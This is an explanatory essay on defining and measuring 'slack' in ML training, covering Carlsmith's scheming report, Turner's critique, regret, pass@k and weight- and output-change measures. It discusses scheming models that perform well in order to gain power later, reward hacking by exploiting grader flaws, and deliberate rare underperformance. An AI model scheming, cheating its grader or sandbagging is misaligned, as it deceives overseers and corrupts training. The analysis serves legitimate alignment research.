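# Defining and measuring slack in machine learning training

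## What is training slack, and what should a measure of it tell us?

Training slack is the extent to which a machine-learning training process allows behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Training with little slack soon removes any behaviour that lowers the model's reward, but after training with a lot of slack, the finished model may still wander from its task or pad its answers. The idea matters mostly to people who try to predict what goals training will give a model. Many of their arguments rely on a difference in reward between two possible models, and the strength of such an argument depends on how sensitive training is to that difference.

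Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made slack part of this debate in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)* (Carlsmith, 2023). He described slack in words but did not specify how to measure it, and it still has no established formula.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given any text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model with its weights is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Changing the weights changes the policy, usually slightly and for many inputs at once.

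Developers shape the policy in two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts each next token, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and the comparison yields a loss, the quantity that training lowers. For one token,

loss = −log p(actual next token).

A model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69; at a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of text, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. That shift is one gradient step:

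θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss and η for the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, repeats the step on sample after sample of the data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards, as a form of fine-tuning, and here the model has no correct next token to match. It produces a rollout, one complete attempt at a training task, such as a program that ought to pass some tests. A reward function returns a number for the rollout. The number may come from the tests, from human raters, or from a second model that imitates the raters. The average reward that a policy π earns over the training tasks is its expected reward,

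J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where τ is a rollout drawn from the policy and R(τ) is its reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, a single rollout produces the step

θ ← θ + η (R(τ) − b) ∇ log π(τ),

where b is a baseline, often the average reward of recent rollouts. If the rollout beat the baseline, the step makes it more probable, and if it fell short, less probable.

The formula contains no term for the best attainable reward. It compares a rollout's reward with the model's recent rewards, and it acts only on rollouts the model produced, so a much better way of doing the task is not directly reinforced if it is never sampled. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) uses "optimise" to mean running a search process, such as SGD, that passes through a sequence of candidate policies and is not guaranteed to reach a global or even a local optimum. Slack is possible because this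 search can stop or stall before it reaches the best policy.

### Carlsmith's low-slack and high-slack regimes

Carlsmith discusses slack in one short section of a long report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). The report is mainly about whether training will produce schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He uses "reward" loosely, for whatever feedback signal the training process turns into gradients. Lower loss in pretraining therefore counts as higher reward, so both pretraining and later training can have slack.

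In a low-slack regime, as Carlsmith describes it, training pushes the model hard towards whatever yields maximum reward. A prediction that training will produce a certain kind of model is then open to a strong objection if that kind of model would earn less reward than its capabilities allow. The same objection carries little weight in a high-slack regime, because training could still produce a model that earns less than the maximum. Slack concerns reward that the model could have earned and did not, so if a model fails a third of its mathematics problems because it cannot solve them, those failures are not evidence of slack.

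He uses two firms as a comparison. One is a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, so the people who remain are intensely focused on profits, or perhaps on what their supervisors take to be profits. At the other, employees drink martinis at lunch, follow projects only vaguely related to the business, and sometimes have to bring in some money.

The comparison combines two differences between the firms. The strict firm tolerates a smaller shortfall, and it also acts on a shortfall sooner. A firm could do one without the other. For example, it might fire people for tiny shortfalls but review them only once every ten years, and an employee who left after the first year would never have felt the pressure. The counterparts in training are the size of the reward difference and the number of updates that act on it. Having both to account for is one reason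 slack has proved hard to measure with a single number.

Carlsmith wrote of slack that he did not "have a great way of making it much more precise", and he thought the whole way of thinking might turn out to mislead. He still guessed that slack probably varies between stages of training, and pretraining looked to him, "naively", like a lower-slack regime than RL fine-tuning. He gave no argument for this and was describing training in late 2023. He also thought that developers might be able to control slack, for instance by training for longer and on more data, and he tentatively preferred less of it.

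It is hard to say how to check the guess about pretraining, because pretraining loss is measured in log-probability per token, while RL reward is measured in whatever units the designers of the reward function chose. To rank the two stages by slack, we first need to identify a quantity they have in common.

### Tolerating less reward is different from failing to tell two goals apart

A model can learn an unintended goal in training for a reason unrelated to slack. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in environments where the only gold things are coins. A model that pursues any gold object earns exactly as much reward there as one that pursues gold coins, so no amount of pressure toward maximum reward favors one goal over the other. This is usually called underspecification, which means that the training data do not determine which of several goals the model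 should learn.

Slack would allow models that get fewer coins. Carlsmith mentions a model that sometimes goes after red things instead of coins, and one that spends a long time thinking before it moves.

Suppose every room holds ten gold coins, each worth one point. The developers later add gold cupcakes to half the rooms, in places that are easier to reach than the coins.

| Model | Average reward, coins only | Average reward, cupcakes in half the rooms |
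|---|---|---|
| Pursues gold coins | 10 | 10 |
| Pursues anything gold | 10 | 7 |
| Pursues gold coins, but chases red things at times | 8 | 8 |

In the rooms with only coins, the reward gap Δ between the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker is zero, so reducing slack would not help separate them. The distracted model is two points behind, and whether it survives training depends on slack. Once the developers add cupcakes, the gold-seeker falls to three points behind and has the lowest reward. This change to the data makes a difference in goals show up as a difference in reward, without making training stricter. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training" and treats it as separate from slack.

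Researchers have seen the gold-seeker's kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running to the right. The agent had not given up any reward in training, because running right had always led to the coin.

Anyone who looks only at the finished model can confuse the two cases, because an unintended behaviour has survived in both. Telling them apart requires knowing how much reward the behaviour earned on the inputs the model actually received. A low-slack process rules out the distracted model but not the gold-seeker, so even a perfect measure of slack would give limited reassurance about what a model has learned.

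### Does earning more reward make a policy likelier?

A measure of slack would help us judge a common inference in the literature on AI goals, that training is more likely to produce policy A than policy B because A would get more reward. Carlsmith relies on this inference in arguments both for and against expecting scheming. A schemer has to reason about its long-term goal, the training process and whether the time has come to defect, and this extra reasoning may reduce its performance. He later suggested that perhaps the strongest single argument against scheming combines two premises, that SGD would favor models that skip the extra reasoning and that slack in training is low enough for SGD to produce the model it favors. Carlsmith allows that the reward gap behind the first premise may be quite small, and the argument fails without the second.

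Turner (2022) had already argued against a similar inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that trained agents will not, in general, make reward their aim. In the algorithms he considered, REINFORCE and the related PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He proposed calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Suppose that a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations that led to the reward were presumably those that recognised and grasped the trash, so the update strengthens them and does not add an interest in the button.

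Turner argues that the objection that training still selects for agents with high reward proves too much. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes) but did not produce creatures that aim at it. He adds that selection for reward is just as much selection for whatever always comes with reward. If the agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that head for red objects. This is the gold-coin problem again, and it would arise even with no slack.

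Turner's remarks on convergence theorems are more relevant to slack. These theorems guarantee, under stated conditions, that an algorithm ends at the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states until the table settles. If a very rewarding drug exists on the far side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location in the table, and the agent goes to get it. A real agent learns from what it tries, and it would quickly kill itself if it tried every action at least once. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents because they will not explore in this way. For slack, this means that a higher-reward policy can be within the model's abilities but have no effect on training because the model never samples it.

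Much of the essay, though, is about motive. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A model that cares about trash could fail to meet this definition even if training had driven expected reward to its maximum. Slack can therefore be very low even if the trained model does not aim at reward. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the claim that reward is not the model's aim. He replied that for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, records a similar objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

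In response to Carlsmith's report, Turner objected that loss constrains training much less tightly than this style of argument assumes. He noted that developers often stop training early because further steps are a poor use of computing power. He also pointed to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. The small model reaches a substantially lower loss this way than it does when trained directly, from random weights, until it stops improving. Ordinary training therefore fails to find weights that would give the small model a lower loss. I think this is the best evidence in the exchange, but Turner gave no figures, and without them we can't tell whether the gap in loss is large compared with the differences that arguments about scheming rely on.

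Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive models Carlsmith's report discusses at length, defended a weaker form of this style of argument. He argued that SGD selects for some combination of low loss and inductive bias, the training method's tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. Because nobody knows how SGD weighs one against the other, he suggested fixing a level of performance and asking which models are easiest to find at that level. Turner denied that anyone knows even this much about how SGD selects models.

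Carlsmith replied more mildly that he had treated the question of how strongly training pushes models to minimise loss separately, in the report's section on slack, and had noted at various points how the answer would affect his arguments. He wrote the section partly because people he talked to, including Turner, disagreed about how much weight to give arguments from lower loss. He added that these arguments do not always favour models that think about their own training, since such thinking uses cognitive resources and can reduce reward. This defence is fair, since the report does not assume that training finds the best policy. But he concedes that the weight of several arguments depends on a quantity no one has estimated.

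The example of evolution shows how much of the disagreement is about that quantity. Turner uses it as a counterexample to selection arguments. Carlsmith uses it as a case of high slack, and says one can imagine much longer selection producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness far more actively. Humans today fit both descriptions, so we would need to know what much more selection would do to decide between them.

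Differences in reward can shape behaviour that no one asked for. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT developed an apparent fixation on goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced it to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, which scored outputs that mentioned such creatures higher than similar outputs that did not. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting outputs to fine-tune new models. The conditions were favourable because the behaviour was easy to produce, already appeared in the samples, and scored higher whenever it appeared. By contrast, a schemer's extra reasoning might reduce reward on only a few tasks, and by too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between rollouts.

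### A different sense of "slack"

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay about whether AI capabilities might suddenly outrun alignment, uses "optimization slack" differently, to mean the gap in time, information and causation between a learning process and the feedback that corrects it. Evolution has immense slack in this sense, because a brain learns for a whole lifetime and selection receives one noisy result at the end. Fine-tuning with human feedback on every output has very little. The essay suggests measuring this slack by the number of unsupervised internal computations between rewarded actions.

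A process can have little slack in one sense and a lot in the other. Raters who comment on every output but approve nearly anything leave a small feedback gap and a lot of training slack. A single strict examination at the end of a long task, repeated over millions of attempts, could leave little training slack despite a large feedback gap. The feedback gap may well deserve its own measure, but we could not use it to tell whether a known difference in reward is large enough to remove a behaviour.

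### Four tests for a measure

A useful measure of training slack has to be defined for a stated behaviour or policy. Carlsmith writes about the degree of slack in a regime as if each training process had one value, but his arguments always compare particular kinds of model. A coding model's training might leave almost no room for programs that fail their tests but plenty for rambling comments. Someone worried about one of these behaviours could not learn from an overall figure how much room the training leaves for it.

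The measure also needs units. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, all the reward gaps grow tenfold, but the tasks and the ranking of policies stay the same. A gap of two points means little unless we know the reward scale. Comparing pretraining with RL also requires some way to convert between log-probability and reward.

Prediction is the hardest test for a measure of slack. If the measure indicates that training leaves little room for a behaviour, that behaviour should become rare or vanish as training proceeds, and should do so more reliably than behaviours with more room by the same measure. In a tie, such as the one between the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker, the measure should not favour either side. A measure that fails this test may still describe a training run accurately, but it cannot support an argument about which models training will produce.

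Finally, someone must be able to estimate slack. A definition based on the best possible policy is clear, but for most tasks nobody knows how much reward that policy would earn. Other quantities are easy to compute from the training records, but outsiders can't compute them when a company keeps those records private.

Four candidates seem worth putting through these tests. All are built from standard machine learning quantities, but none is an established definition of slack.

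- Reward forgone is the expected reward of the best achievable policy minus that of the trained policy.
- Amount of updating is the number of optimization steps that training took, together with how far they moved the weights or the outputs.
- Distance from convergence is how much more reward the same training procedure would add if it continued.
- Behaviour sensitivity is the change in reward or loss when one behaviour changes and the rest of the policy stays fixed.

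## How much reward does the trained model leave unearned?

Reward forgone is the candidate closest to Carlsmith's own wording. If π_T is the policy at the end of training and π* is the best achievable policy, then

reward forgone = J(π*) − J(π_T).

In the rooms where the only gold things are ten coins, the coin-seeker forgoes no reward, while the model that chases red things forgoes two points. Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so J is the success rate and forgone reward is measured in percentage points. For other reward functions, we can divide forgone reward by the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, so that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the result.

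In pretraining, the counterpart to unearned reward is the trained model's average loss minus the lowest achievable loss. That lowest loss is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not be certain of every next token, but nobody knows its value.

### The final shortfall and the shortfall along the way

RL theorists already use a closely related quantity, regret. It adds up the shortfalls of all the policies the learner used during training:

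regret = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

The sum matters when mistakes made during learning cause harm, such as when a program learns which drug to prescribe by trying drugs on patients. Some theorists call the shortfall of the final policy alone "simple regret", which is the same as reward forgone.

Regret and reward forgone can rank two training runs in opposite orders. Suppose one model collects 8 of the 10 coins for 900 updates, then all 10 for the last 100. Its regret is 900 × 2 = 1,800, but its reward forgone at the end of training is zero. Another model collects 8 coins for 100 updates and 9.5 for the remaining 900. Its regret is only 100 × 2 + 900 × 0.5 = 650, but its reward forgone at the end is half a coin. Reward forgone is the relevant measure for arguments about which goals training produces, because those arguments are about the finished model.

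### Which policies count as achievable?

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of its programming tasks. A policy that looked up a correct program for each task in a table would pass them all, so the model falls 40 percentage points short of the best possible policy.

Carlsmith uses a narrower comparison, between the reward the model earns and the reward it could have earned "given its capabilities". If the model completes 60% of the tasks, fails 12% only because it drifts off task or stops early, and cannot do the other 28%, the best policy its present capabilities allow would score 72%. By this standard, it leaves 12 percentage points unearned.

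We could also compare the model with the best result the same training procedure might have reached with more steps or a luckier start. Researchers estimate roughly this when they fit a ceiling to a training curve. If the best such run ended at 66%, a model at 60% falls 6 points short.

The same model leaves 40, 12 or 6 points unearned, depending on what "achievable" means. The reward that the training procedure can reach may be higher than what the model can already earn, because more training may teach it new skills, or lower, because training can miss abilities that the model rarely uses.

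GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, shows how this happens. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the update depends on how each attempt compares with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every A_i is zero and the reward provides no signal on that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group 92% of the time. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites a formal result by Davis and Recht for the extreme case. If the base model, meaning the model before RL,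 cannot generate any correct answers, no algorithm in this family can make progress.

The capability standard fits slack best. Comparing the model with any policy at all counts problems that the model cannot solve, and comparing it with the best policy the training procedure could produce leaves out reward that the model could have earned but training would never have found. But the capability standard is the hardest to apply, because we have to infer what a model could have done from what it did.

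### Estimating the best policy from below

The best policy earns at least as much reward as any policy someone has run, and the easiest way to get a new policy is to change the prompt. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0% of the problems per attempt. After RL it solved 19.3% and tended to begin with "Alright, I have this problem". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its success rate rose to 13.2% without any change to its weights. Measured by the reward later used in RL, the base model had therefore left at least 3.2 percentage points unearned on these problems.

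A search over many prompts can invalidate the bound, because the best prompt's score is probably partly luck, so it needs to be checked on fresh attempts. In this case, repeated measurements of the base model alone ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

A stronger training run gives another lower bound, usually a higher one. This is a bound on what training can reach, which may exceed what the earlier model was capable of. The bound can also be far too low. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have plateaued. When the researchers restarted it and continued for 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate, accuracy under a lenient marking rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

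### Many attempts and the problem of luck

To look for abilities that a model rarely shows, researchers let it try repeatedly. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of recorded attempts, c is the number of those that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record are all failures.

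*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@8 to measure whether training has expanded a model's reasoning capability. But pass@8 can overstate how much reward a model leaves unearned, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. A model with no knowledge of the subject cannot beat 25% on questions with four options, so if it scores 25% by guessing blindly, it leaves no reward unearned. Its probability of being right at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. If we took pass@8 as the score of the best policy, we would wrongly conclude that the model leaves 65 points unearned.

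In best-of-n, the model produces n answers and a selector keeps the one it scores highest. If the grader is the selector, best-of-n has the same problem, and with right-or-wrong rewards its score is pass@n. If the selector has no access to the right answers, best-of-n is a policy that someone could use, so its score is again a lower bound. The same is true of a majority vote among the answers. Both methods use n times as much compute per question, so we have to decide whether a policy with that much extra compute counts as achievable.

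The results of Zhang and colleagues make it possible to compare these estimates for one model. The right-hand column subtracts the base model's success rate, which was 10.0% in the main experiment and 10.3% in the separate experiment with 256 attempts.

| Stand-in for the best policy | Success rate | Reward forgone by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 3.2 points |
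| Base model, majority vote among 16 attempts | 16.7% | 6.7 points |
| Model after RL, one attempt | 19.3% | 9.3 points |
| Base model, any success in 16 attempts | 30.0% | 20.0 points |
| Base model, any success in 256 attempts | 61.6% | 51.4 points |

The estimates differ by a factor of sixteen. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. The model presumably guesses better than that, so luck could account for a good part of the last row.

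Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found an extreme case in a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 attempts, but blind guessing would reach 99% with 128. They propose Cover@τ instead, the fraction of problems that the model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%, so pass@256 depends mostly on whether the model ever solves a problem rather than how reliably it does so.

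A more cautious estimate of unearned reward uses Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time. Dragoi and colleagues tested a base model on five kinds of mathematics problem that were harder than those used in training or different from them. Its average success rate was 8.3%, and it solved 14.9% of the problems at least one time in five. If it could solve all of those reliably, its average would rise by at least 6.6 percentage points. The choice of τ is a matter of judgement, but it has to be well above the success rate of random guessing. On four-option questions, random guessing succeeds one time in four, so it would pass a threshold of one in five on every question.

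Another remedy is to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. A language model usually has to judge the reasoning, and that may not work. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports an audit on mathematics problems in several languages. When the auditors let models write longer responses, pass@64 rose by more than fifty points, but CoT-Pass@64 stayed equal to it, so the check did not correct the estimate for lucky answers.

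### Does RL take a model beyond what it could already do?

If RL only made a model better at finding answers it could already produce, the base model's pass@k, for large k, would be a natural upper limit for the trained model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL with automatically checked answers currently works this way. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

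They then measured something very close to reward forgone, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's success rate on one attempt. They trained a model on 2,000 competition problems with each of six RL algorithms and tested the resulting models on 821 others. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, and they concluded that current algorithms are far from optimal.

Luck does not seem to explain all of these results. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 easy-benchmark problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is unlikely to produce a program that passes a set of tests. But a model that produces one sound solution in 256 attempts may be unable to recognise it. The evaluation identifies it using an answer key, which the model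 does not have. I would therefore not count the 43 points as reward that the trained model could have earned with its present capabilities.

Later work on mathematics mostly supports the finding that ordinary RL adds little at large k. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, RL raised the success rate on one attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the rate was 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% after RL. Cai and colleagues tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that standard RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

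On some other tasks, RL improves the best result a model reaches over many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. It usually fell on mathematics, but rose from 34% to 51% on the BoxNet task, where the base model rarely succeeded. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained with RL to search for information. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen.

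Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 out of 100 within 64 attempts, and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. The researchers call this a substantial expansion, but the numbers are small. On mathematics problems without the tool, where they expected no effect, each model solved three problems that the other did not.

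RL can also improve a model more when a stronger model helps. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the trained model could solve, trained the model on these solutions, and then resumed RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Because the stronger model supplied solutions that the trained model had not found itself, we can't infer from this result what the base models could already do.

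A higher pass@k doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned anything new. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of RL, pass@k can rise or fall just because training changes how often the model uses strategies it already has. The effect is largest on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%, while the average reward on that problem rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If training makes a rare strategy rarer, pass@k can fall sharply while average reward barely changes.

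There is little public evidence of this kind about frontier models. Meta reported in April 2026 that during RL for its Muse Spark model, both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data grew steadily, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. That is compatible with either side of the debate, because the small model that Zhang and colleagues studied also improved at 16 attempts, from 31% to 39%, and lost its lead only at 256.

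The base model's pass@k is an unreliable upper limit for measuring how much reward the trained model leaves unearned. It can be too high because it counts lucky successes and correct answers that the model could not pick out from its other attempts. It can be too low because k attempts may miss a rare ability, and because RL can sometimes take a model past what the base model achieved in many attempts.

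### What if the best policy cheats?

The policy with the highest reward may be one that exploits flaws in the grader. In that case, an honest model forgoes reward by not cheating, and it could have the same score as a lazy model. A developer who reduced forgone reward to zero would have trained a model that cheats. Pass@k makes this worse because a problem counts as solved if even one incorrect attempt passes a faulty test.

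I think the best reply is to accept this and drop the idea that reward forgone is always a defect. Slack concerns the reward that training actually pays, including reward paid by mistake. If cheating would earn more, the difference is the room that training has left for honesty, and anyone who wonders whether honesty will survive further training needs to know how large it is. We can separate it from ordinary underperformance:

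reward forgone = [J(best policy) − J(best honest policy)] + [J(best honest policy) − J(trained policy)].

The first bracket is how much reward cheating can add. The second is how far the trained model's reward falls short of what doing the task well and honestly would earn, and it can be negative if the trained model cheats. Someone has to decide which policies count as honest without relying on the grader, because the grader's mistakes are the reason for separating the two brackets.

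A large first bracket is not reassuring by itself, because slack allows departures from the highest-reward policy without steering them towards honesty. Carlsmith warns against relying on slack to produce a well-behaved model from a flawed reward.

### What if the model could not have done better?

When a model misses reward because it is unable to earn it, the shortfall is not evidence of a competing goal. The capability standard excludes such failures by definition, but applying it still requires finding out which failures come from inability.

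One way to find unearned reward is to look for a small intervention that raises reward without supplying the missing knowledge. The forced "Alright" is a good example, because the word contains no mathematics. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret. They let the base model write, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. The trained model chose the substitutes, though, and knowing what to write at those points may be what the base model lacked, so the result doesn't show that the base model already had nearly all the ability it needed. When they used the base model's own first choices at the same points, after the same opening word, the success rate was 14.7%, against 18.4% with the trained model's choices. We learn even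 less from a failed intervention, since a better one might have worked.

The model may have missed reward within its reach simply because it sampled its tokens at random. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 10.0% when it sampled in the usual way and 16.7% when it always took the most probable token. That is a single run on few problems, but the randomness of sampling would explain a difference of this kind without a competing goal.

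Reward forgone is therefore more informative when it is small. If a model could achieve the same policy without some habit, that policy cannot score higher than the best achievable one, so the habit cannot lower the model's average reward by more than the total forgone. For example, if a model forgoes two points, no habit that it could drop lowers its average reward by more than two points. However, this bound applies only to the average over all tasks. A model that deliberately failed one task in a thousand would lose at most a tenth of a point on average, so even a very small total does not rule out a rare behaviour that loses a lot of reward whenever it occurs.

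## How many updates did training make, and how large were they?

A developer can calculate the amount of updating from the training records and saved copies of the model, whereas calculating forgone reward requires a guess about the best policy. Measuring updates also fits Carlsmith's suggestion that developers might reduce slack by training for longer, since more updates give a difference in reward more chances to affect the model. "Amount" could mean the number of steps, the learning rate times the number of steps, the distance the weights moved, or the change in the model's outputs.

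### Steps and step sizes

The number of steps, T, is the easiest of these to obtain, but it is hard to compare between runs. In an experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), each step used eight rollouts on each of 32 prompts, so 500 steps used 128,000 rollouts. With one prompt per step, 500 steps would have used only 4,000.

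Steps also differ in size, so we multiply the number of steps, T, by the learning rate, η. In the product ηT, one large step counts the same as several small ones. If the learning rate changes during the run, we add up the learning rates of all the steps instead.

How far a given ηT moves the weights depends on the optimizer. In a plain gradient step, a weight moves by η times its gradient. Most language model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so a weight moves by roughly η per step whether its gradient is large or small. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five small models on mathematics problems for 400 steps with η = 0.000003. A weight that moved in the same direction at every step would have moved about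 0.0012 in total. Training became unstable when they raised η above about 0.000005, so developers can increase ηT only so far by taking larger steps.

Adam also weakens the relationship between ηT and reward. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten, plain gradient steps would grow tenfold, while Adam's would stay about the same size. Adam also takes sizeable steps when the gradient is mostly noise, so a run can have a large ηT even if many of its steps cancel out.

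### How far do the weights move?

The distance between the starting and final weights,

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ = √Σ(θ_T,i − θ_0,i)²,

leaves out movement that cancelled. A cruder alternative is to count how many weights changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for published models and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were the same after RL as before. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, kept 86% of its weights through more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. If the number of changed weights measured slack, RL would appear to leave far more of it than SFT.

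Much of this effect comes from how computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction at the learning rate Miahi and Belilovsky used. They found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. A more precise copy of the weights accumulates the small changes until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value.

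In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test that allows for bfloat16's uneven spacing. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is too loose for small weights. With the new test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Among five RL-trained versions of one small model, the two from a project with more than 3,000 steps of training had the fewest unchanged weights (36% and 38%, compared with 46% to 54% for the others). Those two were also trained on more varied tasks, so the extra steps may not be the only reason.

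*Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that RL changes fewer weights than SFT, whichever RL algorithm the developers used. But the contrast largely depends on the storage format. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained with 32-bit numbers instead in *RL's Razor*, they obtained models with identical performance and no sparsity in the updates. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the optimizer keeps its own totals in 32 bits. They also found that RL on different data tends to change the same regions of a network. This finding about where updates go gives no reason to think that a model with more unchanged weights has kept more of its low-reward habits.

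Even an exact weight distance can be a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changed. In one test, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of a network without changing its outputs. A rotation like this can move the weights a long way while the policy stays the same, and a small movement elsewhere may change what the model does on many inputs.

### How far do the outputs move?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two policies by their output probabilities. For a prompt x, the divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π_0 is

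KL(π ‖ π_0) = E[ln π(y|x) − ln π_0(y|x)],

where the average is over outputs y drawn from the trained policy. Researchers then average over prompts. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero only if the policies are the same. Because y is usually a whole response, long responses tend to give larger values, and a figure per token is not comparable with a figure per response.

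Best-of-n gives a sense of the scale. When the selector goes by the reward itself, the resulting policy has a divergence from the original of about

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. To see why, rank all possible answers from worst to best and let u be an answer's position between 0 and 1. The original policy draws u evenly, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. It assumes that the model has many possible answers, none of them very likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate. With only two answers, equally likely at the start, the best of 16 is almost always the better one and the divergence is 0.69 nats.

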